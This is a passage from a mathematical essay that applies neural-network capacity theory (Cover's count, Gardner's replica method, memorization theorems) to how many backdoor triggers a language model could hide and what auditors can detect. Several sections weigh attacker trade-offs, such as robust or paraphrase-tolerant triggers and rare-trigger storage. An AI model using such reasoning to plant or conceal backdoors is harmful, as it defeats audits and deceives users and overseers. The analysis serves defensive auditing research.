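Units with a curved boundary help show how the two figures are connected. Such a unit outputs the sign of a polynomial in its inputs, and its weights are the polynomial's coefficients. Anthony (2026), in *Logarithmic asymptotics for polynomial threshold functions*, proved that the upper limit from Cover's formula gives the leading term of the capacity for polynomials of every degree. When the degree is small compared with n, each coefficient again accounts for about n bits. When the degree reaches about n/2, there are roughly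 half as many coefficients as corners of the cube, and the unit can compute almost every function. Its capacity is then about 2^n bits across about 2^n/2 coefficients, or 2 bits each, as at Cover's critical load. The two cases differ in the number of corners per coefficient.

Both counts also assume that weights can be any real numbers. Since capacity can't exceed the number of bits in the weights, computing every threshold function takes nearly n bits per parameter. At n = 1,000 and 16 bits per parameter, capacity is at most 16,016 bits, less than 2% of what it would be with unlimited precision. Baldi and Vershynin showed that capacity drops to about n bits if every weight must be either 1 or −1.

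Denker and Wittner (1988), in *Network Generality, Training Required, and Precision Required*, estimated how much precision is useful in practice. They argued that if a unit has N connections, its largest weight needs to be only about N times its smallest, so the useful number of bits per weight grows like log N and is about ten for 1,000 connections. They call the argument inexact, and by Xie's count it does leave out nearly all threshold functions, many of which differ from one another on very few inputs. For ordinary engineering, their estimate still seems a more realistic guide than 990 bits.

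One-bit weights are enough for a unit to detect an exact trigger. Suppose the three tokens of the running example reach a unit as 51 digits, each 1 or −1. If we set each weight equal to the matching digit of the trigger, the weighted sum is 51 for the trigger and at most 49 for any other string. With a threshold of 50, the unit outputs yes for exactly one of the 2^51 possible strings. Its weights take up 51 bits, the number needed to specify one of those strings.

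### Layers, bottlenecks and depth

Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks*, apply their definition of capacity to networks of threshold units with binary inputs, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. If the layers have n₁, n₂, …, n_L units, starting with the inputs, the capacity is approximately the sum of

min(n₁, …, nₖ) × nₖ × nₖ₊₁

over all pairs of neighbouring layers. As an upper limit, the sum holds exactly once each layer before the output has at least four units. The true capacity is at least some fixed fraction of it, whatever the depth, unless later layers are exponentially wider than earlier ones.

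In each term, nₖ × nₖ₊₁ is the number of weights between layers k and k + 1, and the first factor is the most bits each weight can contribute on average. If an earlier layer has only m units, the units after it can receive at most 2^m different signals, however many inputs the network has. This limits their capacity to m bits per weight.

A network with 1,000 inputs and hidden layers of 1,000 units therefore has a capacity of up to 1,000 bits per weight. If its first hidden layer had only ten units, each weight into that layer could still contribute 1,000 bits, but each later weight could contribute at most ten.

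The first factor can never exceed n₁, so a network with W weights has a capacity of at most n₁ × W bits. Networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input come within a constant factor of this limit at any depth. Adding layers without changing the number of weights therefore does not change the capacity much, as long as no hidden layer becomes narrower than the input.

For a fixed number of units, wide, shallow networks have more capacity than narrow, deep ones. Thirty thousand units in three layers of 10,000 give a sum of 2 × 10^12 bits, compared with 2.9 × 10^10 for thirty layers of 1,000. The deeper network has only about a seventh as many weights and a tenth as many inputs, but it may compute functions that the shallow one cannot. Baldi and Vershynin cite a proof by Eldan and Shamir that some functions need an exponentially wide hidden layer unless the network has one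 more layer, in which case a manageable size is enough. Capacity measures how many functions are available, so a large capacity doesn't mean that any of them are sophisticated.

The limit of n₁ × W holds even for weights with infinitely many digits. Applied to a threshold network as large as the model in the running example, with 51 binary inputs, it gives

51 × 8 × 10^9 = 4.08 × 10^11 bits.

That is about three times the 1.28 × 10^11 bits in the model's file, and longer prompts would raise it further. At 16-bit precision, the file's size is therefore still the tighter limit.

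### Applying the counts to an audit

An auditor can use Cover's count as a ceiling for a single unit without knowing how it was trained. Whatever the training method or data, a unit with 1,000 weights can produce at most about one in 100,000 of the possible lists of yes-or-no answers to 2,200 inputs. The ceiling also holds when the inputs are not in general position, because that only lowers the number of dichotomies.

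That number can be much lower for realistic data. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, note that data on a low-dimensional structure are usually not in general position. If a unit has 1,000 inputs but its data lie in a flat 50-dimensional subspace, its capacity is 100 patterns rather than 2,000. The capacity is higher for curved structures that spread in more directions. They divide the data into components and find that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans. An attacker who picks unusual triggers may avoid this restriction, so the lower figure applies to typical data and is not a safe upper limit on backdoors.

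Multiplying 8 billion parameters by 2 also wouldn't give the capacity of the model. A network can combine the outputs of its units, and some threshold networks with W weights can produce every labelling of a set whose size grows like W log W. Language models also don't use threshold units. Baldi and Vershynin conjecture that their formula essentially carries over to networks of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise, but they prove this only for a single unit. Memorization theorems address the capacity of ReLU networks by constructing weights that store given data.

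The count for one unit covers one output bit, but specifying one of the catalogue's 1,024 responses takes ten. Ten separate units with 1,000 weights each can store ten-bit responses to about 2,000 random inputs. They store 2 bits per weight, as a single unit does, but only one response for every five weights.

The counts also show only that suitable weights exist, not whether training will find them. For a single unit this matters little, because the standard training procedure always finds separating weights in a finite number of steps if there are any. Training a network with several layers has no such guarantee and may never reach most of the functions counted, so a trained model can store far less than the maximum the counts allow.

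Cover also calculated how often a unit's answers to some inputs determine its answer to a new one. Suppose an auditor knows a unit's answers to P random inputs, and that all the dichotomies it could produce were equally likely beforehand. A new input is ambiguous if the known answers are compatible with both yes and no. Deriving the recursion already involved counting these cases, so the probability of ambiguity is C(P, N − 1)/C(P, N). For large N it stays close to 1 until P reaches 2N, and then falls as N/(P − N). With 1,000 weights, half of all new inputs are still ambiguous after 3,000 answers, and 1% after 101,000. Cover points out that this calculation ignores the tendency of real categories to form clusters, which would make prediction easier.

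Well-chosen inputs are far more informative than random ones. In *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, Anthony (2026) studied the smallest set of labelled examples that distinguishes one threshold function of n variables from all others. This set consists of the inputs at which changing only that input's label would produce another threshold function. Anthony proved that the set contains at most 2n inputs on average, and Xie proved that the average approaches 2n.

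For a unit with 51 inputs, the average is at most 102 strings, although choosing them requires knowing the function. The unit that always outputs no needs far more. Changing its answer on any single string gives a unit with exactly one trigger, which is also a threshold function. An auditor who knows that the component is a single threshold unit must therefore still try all 2^51 strings to prove by tests alone that it never outputs yes.

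## Finding the storage limit for random patterns: Gardner's replica calculation

Cover's count gives the critical load of a single unit that only has to get each label right. It doesn't easily extend to triggers that must survive small changes, to weights of limited precision or to networks of several units. In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner found a more flexible method. She took one set of patterns with their labels and asked what share of all possible weight settings stores them, whereas Cover had counted the labellings a unit can produce. Each further pattern reduces this share, and the critical load is the load at which the share reaches zero. Mézard (1989) points out in *The space of interactions in neural networks* that this gives the capacity of the best possible network, independently of any learning algorithm.

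### The volume of suitable weights

Take a unit with N weights and P = αN random patterns. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no answer, so we can require their squares to add up to N. The possible settings then form the surface of a sphere, and physicists call this model the spherical perceptron. Each pattern has N random inputs x₁, …, x_N of typical size 1 and a random label y, which is 1 or −1. The unit stores the pattern with margin κ if

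y × (w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N)/√N ≥ κ.

The left side is the pattern's distance from the unit's boundary, negative if the pattern lies on the wrong side. For fixed weights and a random pattern, this distance is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a margin of 1 is a typical distance. The Gardner volume V is the share of the sphere where the condition holds for all P patterns.

At margin zero, each weight setting produces exactly one labelling of the patterns, so the volumes of all 2^P labellings add up to 1 and their average is 2^−P. This average does not reveal the critical load. With 1,000 weights and 2,200 patterns, Cover's count shows that only about one labelling in 100,000 has any volume, yet the average is still 2^−2200. As Urbanczik (2002) notes in *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks*, a few labellings with very large volumes must make up for all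 the empty ones.

### Why the calculation averages the logarithm

Suppose that one labelling in a thousand has volume 10^−600 and the others have 10^−700. The average volume is 10^−603, which is 97 powers of ten too large for nearly every labelling. The average of the base-ten logarithm is −699.9, close to the typical value of −700. In a large unit, ln V divided by N also varies little from one set of random patterns to another, so its average describes almost every case.

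Averaging a logarithm directly is hard. Gardner borrowed a method that physicists had developed for spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with random interactions. When n is close to 0, V^n = e^(n ln V) is close to 1 + n ln V. Therefore

⟨ln V⟩ = lim (⟨V^n⟩ − 1)/n as n → 0,

where the angle brackets stand for an average over patterns and labels.

This helps because, when n is a whole number, V^n is the probability that n independent random weight settings all store the patterns. These n copies of the unit are called replicas. We can hold the replicas fixed and average over the patterns. Since the patterns are independent, the result is the contribution of a single pattern raised to the power P.

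For a random pattern, the weighted sums of the n replicas are jointly normal. The correlation between two sums is the overlap of their replicas' weight settings, which is 1 if the settings are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average therefore depends only on the n(n − 1)/2 overlaps between pairs of replicas. The number of overlaps does not grow with N, so in a large unit the average is determined almost entirely by the set of overlaps that contributes most to it.

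Gardner assumed that every pair of replicas has the same overlap, q, an assumption physicists call replica symmetry. It leads to a formula in which n can be any number, so n can approach 0. Taking that limit is the doubtful step, because the derivation covers only whole numbers and the formula might not hold between them.

Another gap in the calculation is that, when a unit of finite size is loaded with more than one pattern per weight, V always has some chance of being exactly zero, which makes the average of its logarithm infinite. Urbanczik avoids this by allowing errors at a penalty, letting N grow, and only then making the penalty infinite.

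### The overlap between solutions

The formula that results is

⟨ln V⟩/N = min over q of { ½[q/(1 − q) + ln(1 − q)] + α ∫ Dz ln H((κ − √q z)/√(1 − q)) }.

Here Dz means that z follows the standard normal distribution, and H(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The part in square brackets comes from the geometry of the sphere, and the integral comes from the patterns.

At the minimum, q is the typical overlap between two random solutions (weight settings that store all the patterns). It is 0 when there are no patterns, because two random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings* (Krauth and Mézard, 1989) gives a value of about 0.5 at margin zero and a load of 0.85. As the load rises further, the solutions become more alike, and q reaches 1 at the critical load.

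To find that load, we can look at the formula near q = 1. The geometric part grows like 1/(2(1 − q)). The part from the patterns falls like the same quantity multiplied by −α ∫_{−κ}^∞ Dt (t + κ)². If α is small, the sum goes to plus infinity as q approaches 1, so the minimum lies at a smaller q and the volume is positive. If α is large, the sum goes to minus infinity, which means that the volume is zero. The two parts balance when

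1/α_c(κ) = ∫_{−κ}^∞ Dt (t + κ)².

*Pseudo quantum advantages in perceptron storage capacity* (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for the critical load α_c before extending the calculation to quantum devices. The right side is the average squared amount by which patterns fall short of the required margin when the weights are chosen at random. Patterns that already have the margin count as zero. At κ = 0, half the patterns fall short and the average over all patterns is ½, so the critical load is the reciprocal, 2, as in Cover's count.

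### The price of a margin

The integral equals (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(κ) is the probability of a value below κ. The table gives the resulting loads. Its last two columns show how often the unit misclassifies a pattern that lies exactly at the margin when a random 1% or 5% of its inputs change sign. If a share ρ of the inputs change sign, the pattern's expected distance from the boundary becomes (1 − 2ρ)κ, with a standard deviation of 2√(ρ(1 − ρ)).

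| Margin κ | Critical load | Labels per 1,000 weights | Errors at 1% flipped | Errors at 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 961 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 520 | less than one in a million | 2% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 200 | practically none | about 2 in 100,000 |

An attacker may want a backdoor that still works when a user changes the trigger slightly, which requires a larger margin κ. At margin 1 the unit needs nearly four times as many weights per trigger as at margin 0. For large margins the critical load is close to 1/κ², so doubling the margin cuts the number of triggers the unit can store to about a quarter.

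An attacker who uses all of a unit's capacity at margin zero gets fragile triggers. In *Properties of the geometry of solutions and capacity of multi-layer neural networks*, Baldassi, Malatesta and Zecchina (2019) describe calculations that place a sizeable share of the patterns right at the boundary in that state. A robust trigger is easier for an auditor to hit, because many nearby inputs also set off the behaviour.

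The error rates in the table apply to random changes. A change aimed straight at the boundary only has to be as long as the margin to reach it, which is about 3% of the pattern's length with 1,000 inputs and a margin of 1. Units whose weights are all 1 or −1 have a stronger guarantee, because flipping one input moves the weighted sum by exactly 2. Krauth and Mézard note that changing the answer of such a unit takes at least κ√N/2 flips, where N is the number of inputs and κ is the margin. With 10,000 inputs and a margin of 1, that is 50 flips.

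The margin measures distance between the inputs that the unit receives, and a change of wording that seems small to a reader may be large by that measure. Replacing one token of a trigger with a synonym can change its token number completely. A margin protects the trigger from such a change only if earlier layers turn both wordings into similar internal values.

### When one label is rare

Backdoors differ from random labels in another way, because very few inputs should set them off. Gardner's method can also handle patterns with unequal labels. Suppose that a share f of the patterns are triggers, which need the answer "yes", while all the others need "no". We give the unit an adjustable threshold θ and set the margin to zero. A trigger's weighted sum, divided by √N, must then be above θ, and every other pattern's must be below it. Averaging the squared shortfall over both groups gives

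1/α_c = min over θ of { f ∫_{−θ}^∞ Dt (t + θ)² + (1 − f) ∫_θ^∞ Dt (t − θ)² }.

When f is small, the best threshold is about √(2 ln(1/f)). This is so high that almost all ordinary patterns are below it from the start and take up little capacity. Each trigger, however, typically falls short by about θ. The right side is therefore close to fθ² = 2f ln(1/f), which gives

α_c ≈ 1/(2f ln(1/f)).

The critical load grows without limit as triggers become rarer, but each label carries less information, about f log₂(1/f) bits. Multiplying the critical load by the information per label gives 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per weight, compared with 2 bits when both labels are equally common.

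The stored information approaches 0.72 bits very slowly. Solving for the best threshold numerically gives the following values.

| Share of triggers | Critical load | Triggers per 1,000 weights | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 19.2 | 192 | 1.55 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 119 | 119 | 1.36 |
| 1 in a million | 50,700 | 51 | 1.08 |

In the running example, a million of the 2^51 strings are triggers, a share of 4.4 × 10^−10. At that share, a unit needs about 34 weights per trigger and stores 0.97 bits per weight. It therefore stores 32.5 bits per trigger, the same figure that counting the possible tables gave. This assumes that the unit receives about 34 million measurements of each string and that these behave like independent random numbers. At 16 bits per weight, the unit would use about 540 bits of memory to store each trigger's 32.5 bits.

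Therefore, 2 bits per weight is still a safe ceiling for a single unit with rare triggers, but the actual limit can be about half that.

### Convex solution sets and separate clusters

Mathematicians have proved the formula for the spherical perceptron at every margin κ ≥ 0 without using the replica method, so that method's doubtful steps no longer matter here. Huang (2024), in *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron*, explains that these proofs rely on convexity. If two weight settings store all the patterns with margin κ, any weighted average of them does too. The average lies inside the sphere, and stretching it back to the surface cannot reduce the margins. The solutions therefore form a single connected region. The rare-label problem has the same structure, because the threshold acts like one more weight.

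With a negative margin, stretching the average can break a condition that held before, so the problem is not convex. Problems with one-bit weights or several layers are not convex either. In such problems the solutions may fall into separate clusters, with solutions much more alike within a cluster than between clusters. A single overlap q then no longer describes them, which physicists call replica symmetry breaking.

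Giorgio Parisi found a way to correct the calculation. One-step symmetry breaking uses one overlap for pairs of solutions in the same cluster and a lower one for pairs in different clusters. Two steps allow clusters of clusters, and full symmetry breaking allows infinitely many levels. In the models below, assuming that all solutions form a single cluster made the predicted capacity too high, sometimes far too high.

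Mézard rederived Gardner's results without replicas, by working out the effect of adding a single pattern or weight to a large unit. His derivation makes it easier to see that replica symmetry amounts to assuming that different weights vary almost independently across the solutions, and that the conditions set by different patterns do too.

### Weights of one bit

In the Ising perceptron, each of the N weights is either 1 or −1. The unit has 2^N possible settings, so its critical load cannot exceed 1. Assuming replica symmetry, Gardner and the physicist Bernard Derrida calculated a critical load of 4/π ≈ 1.27, which exceeds this limit, and they showed that the symmetry must break.

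Krauth and Mézard give a simple argument that comes close to the right answer. The 2^N settings are points scattered over the sphere, so we can expect none of them to remain a solution once the solutions fill less than about 2^−N of the sphere's volume. By Gardner's formula, this happens at a load of 0.85. The argument isn't exact, because the shape of the solution region isn't completely random. Krauth and Mézard used one-step symmetry breaking to predict a critical load of about 0.833.

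At that load the typical overlap between solutions is only about 0.56. On the sphere, the set of solutions shrinks towards a single point as the load rises, whereas with one-bit weights the solutions become fewer but stay far apart.

Proving this prediction took more than three decades. A plain average is misleading here too. Each of the 2^N settings stores all P random labels with probability 2^−P, so the expected number of solutions is 2^(N−P), which falls below 1 only when the load exceeds 1. Both halves of the proof therefore use averages that account for where the solutions are centred.

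Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity Lower Bound for the Ising Perceptron*, proved that solutions exist below a load of 0.833 with a probability that does not vanish as the unit grows. They assumed that a function of one variable, which describes how many pairs of solutions have a given overlap, is negative except at two points. Later work by Xu and by Nakajima and Sun strengthened this result from a non-vanishing probability to near certainty. Huang proved that there are almost certainly no solutions above 0.833, assuming that a related function of two variables is never positive. The best upper limit without such an assumption was 0.847.

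Shmalo (2026) proved both assumptions in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* using interval arithmetic, in which a computer replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. Huang's condition was harder to prove because it covers an infinite plane and the function gets very close to zero far from the centre. Shmalo changed coordinates to turn the plane into a bounded region that a computer could check piece by piece. The critical load at margin zero is therefore 0.83308 to five digits, for both normally distributed inputs and inputs of 1 and −1.

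The one-bit result shows how little a single unit gains from precise weights. With one bit per weight, it can store 0.83 bits of labels per weight, or 83% of its memory. With 16 bits per weight, it can store at most 2 bits of labels per weight, the limit even with unlimited precision, which is 12.5% of its memory. Compressing a model from 16-bit to 8-bit weights halves the limit set by file size, but may not much reduce the number of arbitrary labels a unit can store.

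### Two-layer networks

Physicists have applied the same method to committee machines, which are networks with one layer of K hidden units whose outputs are combined with fixed weights to give a yes-or-no answer. Each hidden unit receives a separate group of inputs in a tree network and all the inputs in a fully connected network. The load is the number of patterns divided by the number of adjustable weights. The calculations assume far more inputs than hidden units.

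If the hidden units are threshold units, capacity per weight grows with width. Urbanczik gives the leading term for large K as

(16/π) × √(ln K) for tree networks and (16/(π − 2)) × √(ln K) for fully connected ones.

These terms are about 13 and 37 for 1,000 hidden units, and about 19 and 52 for a million. They describe very wide networks, and the actual capacity at these widths may be quite different. Assuming replica symmetry gives a capacity that grows like the square root of K, or about 150 for a tree with 1,000 hidden units. This can't be right for very wide networks, because Mitchison and Durbin had proved that capacity per weight can grow no faster than ln K.

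Fully connected networks do better because their hidden units can specialise. At the critical load, the units' weight vectors are slightly opposed to one another and sum to zero, so no single threshold unit can predict the committee's output better than chance. If the vectors were perpendicular instead, a single threshold unit using their sum would match the committee on about 80% of random inputs, and the network could do little more than that unit.

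The storage limit grows with width because a threshold unit's output jumps abruptly. A tiny change in the weights flips some outputs completely, so the answers can be adjusted very finely. In Urbanczik's calculation, the clusters of solutions shrink so quickly that the number of digits needed for each weight rises roughly as the square of the load. The number of bits per weight therefore still limits how much a network can store when its weights have limited precision.

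ReLU units respond gradually to small changes in their weights, and their capacity stays finite however wide the network is. Baldassi and colleagues calculated a critical load of 2/(1 − 1/π) ≈ 2.934 for a very wide tree network of ReLU units, assuming replica symmetry. One-step symmetry breaking lowers this to 2.664. With one-bit weights, they found 0.904 for ReLU units and 0.947 for threshold units. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2024), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, show that calculating the exact threshold for such tree networks with ordinary weights requires full symmetry breaking, so 2.934 and 2.664 are approximations.

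Changing the response function can also raise capacity without adding units. Benatti and colleagues studied a single unit whose output oscillates as its weighted sum increases. Its capacity grows without limit as the oscillation becomes faster. Similarly, the sine function has infinite VC dimension with only one parameter.

Fully connected layers are closer to those in language models. *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Nishiyama and Ohzeki, 2024) calculates the capacity of networks with such layers for several response functions, including the error function (erf), a smooth S-shaped curve.

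| Response function | Assuming replica symmetry | After one-step symmetry breaking |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.50 | 3.81 |
| erf | 7.22 | 4.19 |
| Square of the input | 4 | 3.38 |

These values come from the replica method and have no proof. For tree networks, Nishiyama and Ohzeki cite work by Stojnic that supports the replica values as upper limits.

The ReLU value of 3.81 bits per weight is close to the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues measured in GPT-family models. This may be a coincidence, because the models differ greatly in structure and Morris and colleagues measured how much training had stored rather than how much the weights could hold.

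### What training reaches

To test their predictions, Nishiyama and Ohzeki trained fully connected networks with 10,000 adjustable weights on random patterns. They used gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, with up to 5,000 passes through the data. At each load they trained on ten different sets of patterns.

With ReLU units, training began to fail at a load of about 2.5, roughly two thirds of the predicted 3.81. With erf units, training reached a load of about 3.8, compared with the predicted 4.19, in networks with 50 times as many inputs as hidden units, the shape closest to the theory's assumptions. Erf networks of other shapes gave less consistent results. No network stored patterns beyond the predicted limit, and even one that did would have been strong evidence against the theory. The experiments therefore support the predictions as upper limits but don't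 show that the limits are exact.

Nishiyama and Ohzeki attribute the shortfall to symmetry breaking. They calculate that it begins at a load of only 0.90 for ReLU units and near 3.95 for erf units, the latter close to where training stalled. Once symmetry breaking splits the solutions into separate clusters, gradient descent can get stuck in settings where every small change makes the errors worse, even though solutions exist elsewhere.

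A single unit with a margin of zero or more doesn't have this problem. Annesi and colleagues found that gradient descent falls short of capacity for a single unit with a negative margin, even where typical solutions are not separated by a gap. An algorithm that passes messages between weights and patterns provably reaches capacity in those cases. So when one method fails to train a network beyond some load, another might still succeed.

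With one-bit weights, typical solutions are isolated at any load, so moving from one to another requires flipping a large share of the weights. Algorithms nevertheless find solutions well below the critical load. Baldassi and colleagues attribute this to rare regions where solutions are densely packed. Solutions in these regions also tolerate larger changes to the weights and the inputs than typical ones. If training tends to find solutions in these regions, the backdoors it produces may be more robust than we would expect from the theory of typical solutions, but the network will hold fewer of them.

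## Applying memorization theorems to deep networks and transformers

Gardner's method gives precise storage limits, but only for random patterns and mostly for networks with one or two layers of units. Language models have dozens of layers, and attackers choose their own triggers. Memorization theorems cover deep networks and almost any triggers an attacker might choose. These theorems are less precise because most only give how the number of parameters grows with the number of stored inputs, without constant factors.

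### Guarantees for every labelling

From here on, N is the number of stored inputs, P the number of parameters and L the number of layers. A memorization theorem guarantees that, for any N inputs that meet its conditions and any labels assigned to them, some setting of the weights makes the network give each input its label. The usual condition is that any two inputs are at least a distance δ apart.

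Gardner's critical load, by contrast, applies to almost all sets of random patterns. A VC dimension of N requires only that the network can produce every labelling of at least one set of N inputs. For a single threshold unit, the critical load allows twice as many inputs as the VC dimension.

Like Cover's count, a memorization theorem does not guarantee that training will find the weights. It also does not constrain the network's behaviour on other inputs, where an attacker usually wants the model to behave normally.

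*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) traces this line of work back to Baum, who showed in 1988 that a layer of N/d threshold units can store N inputs of d numbers each if the inputs are in general position. Each unit has about d weights, so this takes about N parameters. Later constructions also needed at least on the order of N parameters, until *Provable Memorization via Deep Neural Networks using Sub-linear Parameters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to about N^(2/3).

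A network can memorize N inputs with fewer than order N parameters only if the inputs are far enough apart. Sontag proved in 1997 that a network needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters if it must be able to memorize any N distinct points. In *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Siegel (2023) showed that order N parameters are also necessary when the distance between inputs shrinks exponentially as N grows. The triggers in the running example are far enough apart, because if we write each three-token string as 51 numbers that are each 1 or −1, any two different strings are at least 2 apart.

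### The VC dimension of deep networks

An auditor needs an upper limit on what a network can store, and the VC dimension provides one. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with P parameters and L layers is at most of order PL log P. They also constructed networks that come close to this limit. For networks of threshold units, the limit is of order P log P at any depth.

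The proof, like Cover's, counts regions in the space of possible weights. For m fixed inputs, the boundaries between regions lie where a small change in the weights would switch some unit on or off for one of the inputs. Within a region, all the labels stay the same. The number of regions that one layer adds grows roughly as a power of m, and the exponent is the number of weights that affect the layer's boundaries.

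A threshold unit outputs one of only two values. Within a region, the signals from earlier layers are therefore constant, so only a layer's own weights affect its boundaries, and the exponents of all the layers add up to P. A ReLU unit can output its weighted sum, which changes with the weights in every earlier layer. Weights near the input then count once for each later layer, and the exponents can add up to as much as PL. A network that can memorize any labelling of m inputs must be able to produce all 2^m labellings, so m cannot be much larger than the sum of the exponents times a logarithm.

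A network with L layers and P parameters has at least one weight per layer, so L is at most P. Goldberg and Jerrum showed in 1995 that the VC dimension of ReLU networks is at most of order P², even if the weights have infinite precision. A network therefore needs at least about √N parameters to be able to fit any labelling of N inputs. If it has L layers, it needs at least about N/(L log N).

Bartlett and colleagues constructed networks that use a technique called bit extraction. In one version, each input specifies a row and a column of a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The network stores the labels for each row as the 1,000 binary digits of a single weight. The first layer selects the weight for the row, and about 5,000 further layers extract its digits and output the one for the column. By their formula, 33,002 parameters are enough to produce any labelling of these million inputs,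 which is about 30 labels per parameter.

This limit doesn't help much with the running example. If the model has 32 layers, PL log₂ P is about 8.4 × 10^12, or 66 times the number of bits in its file.

### Packing many labels into one weight

The table of rows and columns uses inputs chosen to suit the network, but Vardi and colleagues proved that about √N parameters are enough to memorize any N separated inputs. This matches the lower limit apart from logarithmic factors. Their network is 12 units wide but roughly √N layers deep, and it works in three stages.

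The network first turns each input into a single number, using weights chosen so that different inputs get numbers at least 2 apart. It then rounds each number down to a whole number, which serves as an address.

To set the next weights, we sort the inputs by address and divide them into about √N groups of about √N neighbours. For each group, we join the binary digits of all the addresses into one large integer and those of all the labels into another, and store both integers as weights. For each input, the network computes which group the address belongs to and passes on that group's two integers.

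The remaining layers read these numbers from front to back, one address and one label at a time. When an address matches the input's, the network outputs the label in the same position.

Shallower networks can store fewer labels per parameter. For a network with about L layers, Vardi and colleagues divide the N inputs into sets of L² and build a separate narrow network for each set. Placed side by side, these networks use about N/L parameters in total, or about one for every L labels.

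### Counting bits as well as parameters

The √N figure is consistent with the limit set by file size because it allows each weight to take up many more bits. By that figure, the running example's 8 billion parameters could store 6.4 × 10^19 yes-or-no labels, the square of 8 billion. This is 500 million times the number of bits in its file. For that, each weight would need about 8 billion bits, or a gigabyte.

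For N = 10^10 labels, the construction uses roughly 10^5 parameters of roughly 10^5 bits each. That is still about 10^10 bits in total, or one per label, the minimum for arbitrary labels.

These round figures leave out the addresses. For 10^10 three-token strings, each written as 51 digits of 1 or −1, the theorem's formula allows about 76 bits per address, so the network holds about 77 bits for each yes-or-no label. This overhead appears in the theorem as a logarithmic factor, because the length of an address grows only like log N.

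Vardi and colleagues also proved that such long weights are unavoidable. ReLU networks with P parameters of B bits have a VC dimension of at most order PB + P log P. The P log P term comes from specifying which units each weight connects, and disappears if the layout is fixed, as in the running example. To store N labels with N^0.75 parameters, for instance, a network needs weights of about N^0.25 bits.

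Conversely, about N/B parameters are enough if each has about B bits, for any B up to √N. Ignoring addresses again, 10 million weights of 1,000 bits could store 10^10 labels, as could 625 million weights of 16 bits. So at any fixed precision, the number of parameters is again proportional to the number of labels.

In ReLU networks, making weights longer than about √N bits does not reduce the number of parameters further, because the lower limit of √N parameters holds at any precision. Other response functions allow information to be packed into fewer parameters. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (Cheng, Wang and Wang, 2026) shows that d + 1 hidden units can approximate any continuous function of d ≥ 2 inputs to any desired accuracy. These networks store almost all the information about the function in a single whole number, and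 a specially designed response function looks up its digits. For functions of three inputs with limited slope, halving the permitted error makes this number about eight times as long. One version comes within a constant factor of the smallest possible number of bits.

### Triggers that must survive small changes

In robust memorization, every point within a given radius of a stored input must receive the same label as that input. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, worked out how the number of parameters needed depends on this radius. They express the radius as a ratio ρ, dividing it by half the smallest distance between two inputs with different labels. At ρ = 1, the regions around the closest two such inputs would touch, so ρ must be below 1.

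They proved that the following parameter counts are enough for inputs of d numbers each, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors and not counting the weights that read the input.

| Radius ratio ρ | Parameters that are enough |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | N × d^(1/4) × ρ^(1/2) |
| Above 1/(5√d) | N × d² × ρ⁴ |

In the middle range, the network may mislabel a share of the points near a stored input, but one can make this share arbitrarily small. Doubling the radius raises the number of parameters by about 40% in the middle range and multiplies it by 16 in the top range. With 4,096 numbers per input, the top range begins at a ratio of 0.3%, so any substantial tolerance falls within it.

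These figures come from particular constructions, and better ones may exist. Kim and colleagues also proved lower limits, which are much smaller than these figures when the radius is large. For some sets of inputs, the first hidden layer must have at least ρ² times d units if N is larger than d. At ρ = 0.5 and d = 4,096, that means 1,024 units with about 4.2 million weights. Without the robustness requirement, the first layer needs only one unit.

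The reason is that changing the input in many directions has no effect on a layer with few units. If two inputs differ only in these directions, the network gives them the same label. Kim and colleagues give one label to the point where all d numbers are 0 and another to the d points where one number is 1 and the rest are 0. If the first layer has too few units, some point close to the zero input differs only in these directions from some point close to one of the others, so the network must mislabel one of them. All stored inputs share this first layer, so the size it needs does not grow with the number of triggers.

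Their other lower limit comes from the VC dimension. A class of networks that can robustly store any N inputs must have a VC dimension of at least about N/(1 − ρ²), until this reaches order Nd. The weights need at least that many bits, so the minimum is a third higher at ρ = 0.5 than at ρ = 0, and about five times as high at ρ = 0.9. It is unclear how close real networks could get to this minimum.

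Like Gardner's margin, a radius does not by itself make a trigger tolerate paraphrase. Suppose the trigger is "the garden gate is open". An attacker might want "someone left the gate open" to activate the behaviour too, but not "the garden gate is closed". Measured token by token, "the garden gate is closed" is closer to the trigger than the paraphrase is, so any radius that includes the paraphrase also includes the sentence the attacker wants to exclude.

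The attacker could store each paraphrase as a separate trigger, which uses capacity, or attach the trigger to internal values that reflect meaning. In the second case, the theorems on robust memorization apply to those internal values.

Requiring robustness can only lower the number of arbitrary triggers that fit in a network. A network that robustly stores N triggers also stores N exact ones, so an upper bound for exact triggers also holds for robust ones.

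### Transformers

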